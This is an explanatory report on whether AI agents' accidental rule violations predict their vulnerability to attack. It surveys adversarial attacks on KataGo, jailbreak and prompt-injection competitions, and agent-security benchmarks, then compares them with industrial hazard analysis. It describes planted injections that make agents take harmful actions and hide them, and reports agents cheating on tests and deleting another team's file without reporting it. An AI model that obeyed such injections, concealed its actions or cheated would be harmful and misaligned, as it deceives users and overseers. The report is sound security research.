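Recent evidence shows such a gap in programs that learned games by playing against themselves. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared removing some of a program's available moves at random with letting an adversary choose which to remove. The adversary's choices did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a simplified poker game with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531 states. The gap grew with the size of the game, much as the gap between noise and attack grows with the size of a picture. These are very small games, though, and an outsider can't usually take away an agent's options.

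### The Go program that looked unbeatable

The game of Go provides the clearest case of a system with few accidents and a serious weakness. Two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human. When the top professional Shin Jinseo played it in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and extra time because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

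In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and it learned only from its own moves. It could test how KataGo would respond to any position but couldn't see KataGo's internal numbers. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

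The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play far above human level. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. But it was not a good Go player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

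lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, gave a likely explanation. Lightvector is the online name of David Wu, who created KataGo. In Wu's simplified account, the program judges a group's safety by following its stones in each direction and counting the empty points beside them. On a ring, it never reaches an end, so it counts the same points again and again and concludes that the group is very safe. Wu estimated that this faulty method works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games. Self-play therefore gave the program little reason to learn a better one.

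A low accident rate can hide such a weakness because, as with an agent's log, it depends on how often the dangerous situation arises when nobody is trying to create it. Suppose a decisive ring appears in one ordinary game in a thousand and KataGo misjudges it 97% of the time. KataGo would then lose about one game in a thousand to this flaw, and nobody looking at its results would notice. If an adversary could create a ring in every game, KataGo would lose 97% of its games.

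However, the accidents that did happen involved the same weakness that the adversary later exploited. Wu had tested other Go programs a couple of years earlier and found that they often misjudged ring-shaped groups. But Wang and colleagues report that nobody knew an opponent could exploit this consistently, and that they didn't know about the weakness until their adversary found it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had taken advantage of it. An engineer ranking KataGo's known mistakes by frequency would have put this one near the bottom.

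The adversary could train against an exact copy of its target, an advantage few outsiders have against a company's agent. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

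### Attempts to fix the weakness

The first fix was for a different flaw. When KataGo played without looking ahead, an earlier adversary had beaten it by tricking it into ending the game too soon. The researchers added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this adversary discovered the ring attack.

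The ring attack was much harder to stop. From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions he had picked by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against a version of KataGo that looked ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still used a ring, but in a different part of the board.

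Tseng and colleagues tested this defence again after KataGo had received more training, and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness. The table shows how often each defended program lost to an adversary trained against it.

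| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some form of the ring attack. A human player can defend against one variation about as easily as another, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed on the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

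They also found a new attack unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the capture. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training the adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that the ring adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move instead of 4,096. Another adversary beat the program produced by the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, and in 4% when it examined 4,096. KataGo's training has continued since these tests, so the current version may be harder to beat.

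In these experiments, it was easy to defend against one fixed attack and much harder to defend against an adversary that could adapt. The same could happen when a developer corrects an agent's accidental rule violation. If the developer replays the original trigger and the agent no longer breaks the rule, the fix works for that trigger, but an attacker can try others that exploit the same weakness.

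## Whether the agents that slip most are the easiest to attack

Accidents predict attacks in the ranking sense if the agents that break the most rules by accident are also the easiest to attack. Many studies measure only accidents or only attacks, so most comparisons must draw on separate studies with different tasks and scoring. The evidence is limited and mixed.

### Three models with both scores

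Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, scores models on both cheating and resistance to attack. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This counts as an accidental violation in the broad sense because nobody was trying to cause the deletion.

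The attack scores come from jailbreaks, in which a user tries to persuade a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The table gives the share of runs that involved cheating and the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
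| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The order of the models is the same in every column. A rank correlation expresses this kind of agreement as a number:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's place in one ordering and its place in the other. ρ is 1 when the orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Here every d is zero, so ρ is 1.

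But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would agree this well by chance one time in six. Two of the three models are also closely related and come from the same developer. And in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while the small firm's email agent has to resist attacks from outsiders.

Results for other models loosely fit the same pattern. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. In Gray Swan's public attack competition of November 2026, which tested 24 models, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts)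 and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). So OpenAI did well on both measures and Nvidia did badly on both, though not necessarily with the same models.

A convincing test needs more than the three models above. To be significant at the 5% level, ρ must reach about 0.79 with seven models, 0.56 with 13 and 0.45 with 20. The cheating test covers 20 models, and the tracker also has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, so comparing models' scores on the two would be a much better test.

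### Harm from harmless requests

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* measured something closer to ordinary accidents. Its search program, AutoElicit, starts from 361 seeds, each of which pairs an ordinary task with a plausible harm and a first rewording of the task. Other models check each reworded request before the agent gets it, to make sure the request sounds like something a user would say, has a safe reading and doesn't ask for the harm outright. If the agent behaves safely, the search continues for up to ten rounds.

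The table shows how often the search led to harm when GPT-5 did the rewording.

| Agent | Operating-system seeds | Led to harm | Multi-application seeds | Led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 109 | 72.5% | 194 | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 136 | 81.6% | 171 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 85–87% | 60 | 85–87% |

The automatic judge rated the harm as high or critical in about 15% of runs with Opus, the stronger Claude model, compared with about 10% of runs with Haiku. Many of the requests that led to harm didn't state a limit. For example, a vague request to clean up led the agent to delete too much.

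For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only seeds from tasks that had caused no harm in five ordinary runs. Five runs can easily miss a task that sometimes causes harm. A task that causes harm in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of passing this filter (0.9⁵), and ten more runs without any rewording would then have a 65% chance of producing harm at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Some of AutoElicit's success may therefore come from repeated attempts. The rewording probably matters too, since two adapted versions of an earlier search method did substantially worse on the operating-system seeds.

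The rates also depend on an automatic judge that is sometimes wrong. Three researchers reviewed a sample of its verdicts by majority vote. They confirmed 79.5% of the sampled runs it had marked harmful and 98% of the 50 it had marked harmless. If only 79.5% of all the harmful verdicts for Opus were correct, its true rate would be closer to 70% than 86%.

Human review lowered the judge's counts more in one follow-up test. The researchers reran the search on Opus 4.5, using the seeds that had led Haiku to the most severe harms. When GPT-5 did the rewording, the judge found harm in 93.3% of the operating-system seeds and 90.0% of the multi-application ones, but people confirmed it in only 56.7% and 80.0%. For the newer Opus 4.6, the judge found harm in 80% and 70%, and people have done only a preliminary check of those results.

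The researchers then tried 117 human-verified rewordings on seven other agents, running each one three times per agent. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the rewordings caused harm at least once. On all seven agents, rewordings found with Opus caused harm more often than those found with Haiku.

### The injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack rates for some of the same models from a three-week public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The organisers built 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The main results exclude four scenarios that were used in a pilot.

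In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give a final reply that hid what had happened. For example, one attack had to make an agent that was checking for urgent messages mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

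Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. A real outsider would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates also count the participants' failed experiments.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. The rate was 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 with reasoning, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and Opus in 13 of them.

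Across all the models, attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). But attacks on Opus succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool calling (0.6%), as did attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%).

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, the most susceptible model. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. AutoElicit's rewordings also transferred better if they had worked on Opus. In both studies, testing the more resistant or capable model produced inputs that worked widely on other models.

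### Claude Opus 4.5 in both tests

Of the 13 models tested, Opus 4.5 was the one against which prompt injections succeeded least often, but benign rewording still led it to cause harm in most seeds. Both tests also included Haiku 4.5.

| Model | Harm after benign rewording | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85–87% of seeds | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61–73% of seeds | 1.3% of attempts |

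The model that slipped more was harder to inject, the opposite of what the ranking claim predicts. But with only two models, ρ can only be 1 or −1, so a reversal would occur about half the time by chance. The filter for harmless tasks also applied to Haiku but not to Opus, which may have inflated the Opus rate. Sonnet 4.5 can't serve as a third point because *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* tried only borrowed rewordings on it and didn't run a search against it.

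The two percentages for Opus also measure different things. AutoElicit's figure is the share of seeds for which at least one of up to ten rewordings led to harm, while the competition's is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Counted by scenario, the competition's figure is 35%, since participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts, or more than 300 per scenario.

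We can also convert in the other direction. If each rewording worked independently with the same probability p, then an 86% success rate after ten tries means

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.86, so p ≈ 18%

Allowing for the judge's errors lowers this to about 11%. Both figures are rough, because the rewordings improved from round to round and some seeds were easier than others. By either figure, the success rate per try is still at least twenty times the injection rate, rather than the 170 times that the raw percentages suggest.

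Some of the remaining gap comes from what counted as success. AutoElicit's judge accepted any unsafe behaviour it detected, while an attacker in the competition had to cause one particular action and usually hide it. The gap remains even without the requirement to hide the action, because the most robust models, including Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in only about 1% to 3% of cases.

AutoElicit searches for requests that cause harm, much as an attacker would. The main difference is that it uses only innocent wording. Its results show that such requests exist for most seeds and are fairly easy to find. They don't measure how often real users type such requests, so neither number is an accident rate in normal use.

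### Whose words the agent trusts

The two tests also change different parts of what the agent reads. AutoElicit rewords the user's request, which the agent is supposed to follow, while the competition changes outside material, which the agent is supposed to treat only as information. So an agent can be good at ignoring instructions in outside material and still be poor at guessing what its user would object to.

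The two skills may even conflict. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks in which each instruction and screen is harmless alone but harmful in combination. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for a client named Mei. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, but according to her record, Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A careful assistant would stop and ask before booking.

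The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models made the harmful booking, or its equivalent, in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, although they had almost always opened the page containing the decisive fact. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, the rate fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. The same sentence was much less effective when the agent read it on a screen.

This suggests how an agent could become harder to attack while causing more accidents. Suppose a developer trains the firm's email agent to give little weight to anything it reads in messages. A stranger's planted instruction will then have less effect, which lowers the attack success rate, but so will a customer's note that a document is confidential, which raises the number of accidents. Zhou and colleagues didn't attack their agents, so it's only a guess that real training has this effect.

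The proprietary models in the same study did much better. All five configurations, which used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, caused the harm in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five achieved this partly by doing less, completing only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching safe tasks, compared with 91.8% to 99.6% for the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models.

Opus 5 caused little accidental harm here, but in Anthropic's attack tests, 90.93% of attempts against it succeeded on coding tasks and only 0.18% on computer use. Its low accident rate could therefore accompany a very high or very low attack success rate, depending on the task and the attacker.

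### Weak agents can look safe

Capability could create a correlation between accidents and attacks even if they had no weakness in common. If capability were the only link, and the relationships were linear,

correlation of accidents with attacks = (correlation of accidents with capability) × (correlation of attacks with capability)

If both correlations on the right were −0.7, accidents and attacks would correlate at 0.49.

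In the injection competition, capability was a poor guide to robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 across the 13 models between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. With so few models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29. If the true value is −0.31, capability alone could produce a correlation of at most 0.31 between accidents and attack success. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the American government centre that helped analyse the results, also notes that more capable models were not uniformly more robust.

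An agent can resist attacks just because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 87 long tasks in simulated systems and planted instructions in the data, using six styles of attack. Automatic checks measured how much of the user's task and of the attacker's task each agent completed. The table averages the results over the six styles.

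| Model | User's task completed | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.1% | 26.8% |

Qwen3-4B completed the least of both the attacker's work and the user's. Mou and colleagues attribute its low attack rate to poor instruction-following. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.5, below the 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven models, and it falls to 0.2 without Qwen3-4B. Poor instruction-following also doesn't explain the results for every attack. With the plainest style, Qwen3-4B completed 3.7% of the attacker's task and GPT-5 only 1.2%. With the style that worked best on GPT-5, Qwen3-4B completed 30.9% and GPT-5 completed 59.1%.

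Testing the same model before and after extra training gives a cleaner comparison. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked examples, Qwen3-4B completed 67.3% of users' tasks, up from 38.2%, and 29.9% of attackers' tasks, up from 25.1%. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's completion rate on users' tasks from 67.6% to 74.2% but lowered its rate on attackers' tasks from 36.1% to 22.5%. So an agent that gets better at users' tasks may become easier or harder to hijack.

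Low capability can also make an agent seem less prone to accidents. In the hot-tub study, the small agent UI-TARS-1.5 caused harm in 45.8% of runs, compared with 82.2% for OpenCUA-32B. However, UI-TARS completed only 60.0% of the matching safe tasks, while OpenCUA completed 98.7%. Dividing each harm rate by the completion rate gives about 76% for UI-TARS and 83% for OpenCUA, which removes most of the apparent difference in safety.

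An agent that can barely operate a computer would therefore score well on both measures. Including several such agents in a comparison would raise ρ, but mostly because agents that get little done also cause little harm. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how much ordinary work each agent completed and comparing agents of similar ability.

Training methods may be another common cause. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that training techniques shape cheating, "and not just raw capability". The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the institute's results from 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Cheating did not fall steadily with newer models, though differences this small could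 be chance.

Dziemian and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about injection, where a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability. A developer that works hard to prevent both accidental violations and attacks would then rank well on both. This could explain why OpenAI's models beat Google's on both cheating and jailbreaks in Gray Swan's tests. Agreement between the rankings would help a buyer, but it wouldn't mean that any particular accident reveals a weakness an attacker could exploit.

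### The software around the model

Comparing models leaves out the rest of the agent, which can also affect the accident rate. In OverEager-Bench, Sonnet 4.6's accident rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in. If the product affects attack rates as much, an accident rate from one product can't be combined with an attack rate from another, even when the model is the same.

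In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues measured this influence on attacks. They ran one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent frameworks (the software that handles an agent's planning, memory and tools). The agents answered research questions over many turns while the testers applied 14 classes of attack. A run counted as a security break if, for instance, the agent used a tool it had no permission for, followed instructions from someone without authority, or changed its goals because of planted text.

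The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. This 22-point spread is close to the 27-point spread in Sonnet's accident rates, but the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is far smaller, at less than 2 compared with about 25. The tests differ too much to say which comparison is fairer, but both suggest that the framework matters.

These results don't show that the frameworks that slip most are also the easiest to attack. Only OpenHands, formerly called OpenDevin, appears in both the accident and the attack results. Its break rate under attack was 42%, the fourth highest of the eight frameworks. Its accident rate was the lowest in OverEager-Bench and the highest in SNARE, so the comparison could support either answer.

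The break rates also need some caution because the reported figures are inconsistent. A table in the study marks all eight frameworks as exposed to direct prompt injection, which under the study's rule means a break rate of at least 30% in each, but the text gives an average below 20% for that class. The error may not affect the overall order.

The settings that Puppala and colleagues varied could plausibly affect accidents too. With looser settings, such as more retries, broader tool access or weaker isolation, the break rate rose from 22% to 49% for attacks that abuse code execution and from 18% to 46% for attacks passed from one agent to another. An agent with broad access and many retries also has more opportunities to delete the wrong file even without an attacker. But the rates for poisoned search material and manipulated plans rose by less than 10 percentage points, so an operator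 who tightened these settings after an accident would leave much of the exposure in place.

An agent's vulnerability to one kind of attack only moderately predicted its vulnerability to another. Vulnerability to attacks that confuse an agent about who has authority correlated at 0.63 with vulnerability to attacks that replace its goal, and at 0.58 with vulnerability to attacks that take over its tools. A count of accidental rule violations is therefore unlikely to predict vulnerability to attack much better.

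A larger attack study makes the accident rankings look even less useful. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and tested agents on several frameworks. Claude Code was the most robust, although about 25% of attacks on it still succeeded. Google's ADK was the easiest for an outsider to attack, with a 55.7% success rate. In OverEager-Bench, however, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accident rate of all 15 combinations, so a buyer who judged security by that rate would have rejected the product that did best under attack.

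The two studies used different models, so this mismatch could come from the model, the framework or the tasks. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run both kinds of test on the same grid of products and models. OverEager-Bench already has accident rates for 15 combinations, and researchers could test all of them against one fixed set of planted instructions and one attacker that adapts. With 15 agents, a rank correlation of about 0.52 would be statistically significant by the usual standard if the agents were independent. Agents that share a model or a product are not independent, so the real threshold would be higher.

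## How industrial plants joined hazard analysis to threat modelling

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries already have a routine for reasoning from accidents to attacks. They list accidents that could happen at the plant, including many that never have, and ask whether someone who had taken over the control system could cause each one. The list comes from hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system can cause unintended harm. Asking whether an intruder could cause each accident is part of threat modelling, the systematic search for ways an adversary could misuse a system.

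### A reactor and its controls

Consider a chemical reactor, adapted from an exercise that Thomas sets in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*. A catalyst flows into a closed vessel and starts a reaction, which releases heat and raises the pressure. Cooling water carries the heat away. A computer opens and closes one valve for the catalyst and another for the water, and an operator starts and stops the process from a screen. If the water stops while the catalyst keeps flowing, the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. (In Thomas's version, the danger is a release of toxic chemicals.)

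Sensors report the temperature and pressure to the computer, which repeatedly compares them with the values the operator wants and adjusts the valves to correct any difference. According to *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019), plants have almost entirely replaced their older electronic and pneumatic controls with computers over the past few decades. Computers control the process more precisely and share data across the company, but they can also give outsiders a way in.

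A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* explains that the system mostly plays no part in running the process and acts only if safe limits are exceeded. In the reactor, the safety system has its own pressure sensor and its own shut-off valve on the catalyst pipe. If the main computer fails and the pressure climbs too high, the safety system closes that valve. But its controller is usually a computer too, so an attacker may be able to reprogram it, as the Triton attackers tried to do in 2017.

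### HAZOP

The most common and thorough way to list a plant's possible accidents is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes an international guide to the procedure, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). American regulations require plants with significant hazards to carry out a HAZOP or a similar analysis, and to revalidate it every five years.

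A team of operators, engineers and safety specialists divides the plant into sections with similar operating conditions. For each section, the team goes through a standard set of deviations from normal, such as high pressure, low temperature or reverse flow. The team asks what could cause each deviation, what would happen if nothing stopped it, and which safeguards exist. For the reactor, one line of the worksheet might look like this:

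| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | The control computer fails and closes the water valve while catalyst is flowing | The vessel bursts and kills people nearby | An alarm alerts the operator, who stops the catalyst; the safety system closes the shut-off valve |

The team works out the consequence assuming that no safeguard operates. This is also useful for security, because an attacker may have switched the safeguards off.

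Some industries use fixed rules instead, which record the safeguard but not the accident it prevents. In Marszal and McGlone's example, an American boiler code requires the fuel valves to close automatically if the gas pressure gets too high. The code leaves out the reason, which is that excess gas can blow out the flame and form a cloud that later explodes. An engineer with only the code would know the valves must close, but would have to work out what an attacker could do by keeping them open.

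### Layer of protection analysis

A HAZOP team usually judges by experience whether the safeguards are good enough. Layer of protection analysis puts numbers on that judgement. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, explains that it takes the accidents, their severity, their causes and the likelihood of those causes from the HAZOP. The calculation for one cause and two safeguards is

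accidents per year = frequency of the cause × chance that the first safeguard fails × chance that the second fails

Suppose the control computer wrongly closes the water valve once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The vessel then bursts

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. The engineers compare this with the highest frequency the company will tolerate for an accident of that severity. According to Chambers, they need no further safeguard if the result is at or below the target. If the company tolerates one such burst in 10,000 years, the reactor just passes.

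The method's originators don't think it should always replace the team's judgement. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) says that the "fuzzy" estimates of individual team members often add up to an excellent assessment, and recommends the calculation mainly to keep decisions consistent. It also stresses that the analyst has to get the severity right first.

Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the cause and the safeguards fail independently. Chambers (2016), in a presentation for the British safety regulator's laboratory, lists independence among the rules of the method. Suppose the alarm and the safety system share one pressure sensor, and that this sensor causes all of the safety system's 1% failure rate. The alarm then fails every time the safety system does, so it adds no protection. The expected frequency is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one burst in 1,000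 years.

An attack can break the assumption. Someone who controls both the main computer and the safety controllers can close the water valve, silence the alarm and disable the shutdown at the same time. Bursts from this cause would then happen as often as such attacks succeed. One successful attack every 50 years would add 0.02 bursts a year, 200 times the original result. But nobody knows the real frequency, and Marszal and McGlone consider it impossible to determine.

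### Security PHA Review

Marszal and McGlone's solution, Security PHA Review, avoids estimating how often attacks happen. (PHA stands for process hazard analysis, the general name for HAZOP and similar studies.) The analyst takes the accidents already on file and, for each one:

1. Checks whether a computer command could produce the cause. If not, the analyst moves on to the next accident.
2. Checks whether an intruder could defeat every safeguard through the control system. If even one safeguard would still work, the analyst moves on.
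3. Looks up how severe the consequence would be. A minor one is left to ordinary computer security.
4. If the consequence is severe, recommends a safeguard that an intruder can't reach, or sets a required level of computer security.

The reactor fails this review even though it passed the layer of protection analysis. An intruder can close the water valve with a computer command, disable the alarm, and freeze the operator's screen at its last normal reading, so the operator never learns that anything is wrong. The safety system runs on a programmable controller, which the intruder may also have taken over, and the reactor has no other safeguard to keep the vessel from bursting.

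The usual remedy is a mechanical relief valve. A spring holds the valve shut until pressure in the vessel forces it open, and the contents then vent to a disposal system. The valve has no computer and takes no commands, so it opens whether a faulty program or an intruder caused the pressure. It still has to work and be large enough to release gas as fast as the reaction produces it. An enforced rule has a similar role in an agent.

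Many plants already have such protection. Marszal and McGlone note that US state laws require relief valves on virtually all pressure vessels, so a real reactor would probably have had one from the start. In one of their examples, a vessel that separates liquid from fuel gas can burst if a computer-controlled valve closes. An intruder could close the valve and hide the alarm, but the relief valve would still open, so the analyst doesn't need to add another safeguard. They think safeguards like this explain why cyberattacks on plants had caused so little physical damage by 2019.

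Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes an accident that releasing pressure through a relief valve wouldn't prevent. A reactor needs a flow of cool hydrogen to keep its temperature down. If the flow stops, the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, until the vessel and its pipes melt. Marszal adds a second temperature sensor and connects it to a simple analog relay. When the sensor's current shows that the reactor is too hot, the relay cuts the power to a valve, which closes. The sensor and relay do what the digital safety system does, but they have no program for an intruder to change.

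The case for building such a copy depends on how severe the accident could be. In Marszal's first version of the example, a fire might kill one person, and the plant could meet the required level of computer security with measures it already understood. In the second version, a toxic cloud might kill several people outside the plant. That risk called for the highest level of security, which few plants can achieve, so adding the relay made more sense.

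Marszal and McGlone claim that after a full review, an intruder at an operator's station, with complete access and training, might shut the process down but could not do physical damage. This assumes that the file contains every serious accident and that each mechanical safeguard can handle the worst an intruder could do. The claim also leaves out the cost of a shutdown, and the threat of that cost might be enough for blackmail.

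### The argument from accident to attack as a procedure

Security PHA Review uses the same argument that links an agent's accident to a possible attack. The table lists the argument's premises beside the analyst's questions.

| Premise about an agent's accident | Question about a plant's accident |
|---|---|
| No enforced rule stopped it | Could an intruder defeat every safeguard? |
| An outsider could supply the trigger | Could a computer command produce the cause? |
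| The outsider could make it happen reliably | None, because the analyst assumes the intruder has full control |
| The result would serve the outsider | How severe would the harm be? |

The first premise is much more useful for plants than for agents. A HAZOP, unlike a log of an agent's violations, also lists accidents that the safeguards would prevent. Analysts can therefore rule out many of the listed accidents by checking which safeguards would still work against an intruder.

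Marszal and McGlone use severity in place of the attacker's gain because they expect attackers to prefer the targets that would cause the most destruction. This assumption makes more sense for sabotage than for theft.

The analyst also starts with the physical process, then turns to the computers. Marszal and McGlone criticise methods that start by listing the control equipment and asking what might happen if someone hacked each item. A hacked controller could do almost anything, so the analyst has no clear place to stop listing outcomes and may overlook a relief valve that makes most of them harmless. *Leveraging Existing PHA Studies to Assess Cybersecurity Risk* adds that analysts who start from scratch often demand more computer security than the plant needs.

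A 2017 technical report from the International Society of Automation has a step very similar to their book's reuse of the accident file. As the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance describes it, the analyst looks for accidents whose cause and barriers are all "hackable".

The file can also help an attacker. Marszal and McGlone point out that a description of how a boiler explodes should interest anyone who wants to cause an explosion. A detailed log of an agent's accidents would be useful to an attacker in the same way, so an operator who keeps one has to protect it.

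### STPA and its security versions

A HAZOP finds accidents by looking for deviations from normal, but some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to turn off its engines as soon as it touched down. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Nobody had included this known behaviour in the software's requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

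Leveson and Thomas argue that methods built on chains of failures can't find such accidents, because no single part failed. Their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, and then why a controller might give them.

The first step is to name the losses the owners want to prevent, such as deaths or lost production, and the hazards that could lead to them. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* defines the reactor's hazard as having catalyst in the vessel while no water flows through the cooling condenser. This condition could make the vessel burst.

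Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In the reactor, the operator tells the computer to start or stop, the computer opens or closes the valves, and the operator and the computer both receive information about the plant.

For each command, the analysts then ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. The table is a shortened version of the results for the reactor. X stands for a time limit that the engineers have to work out.

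| Command | Dangerous to omit | Dangerous to give | Dangerous timing | Dangerous to stop too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | When the catalyst valve is open | | More than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens | Before the valve is fully open |
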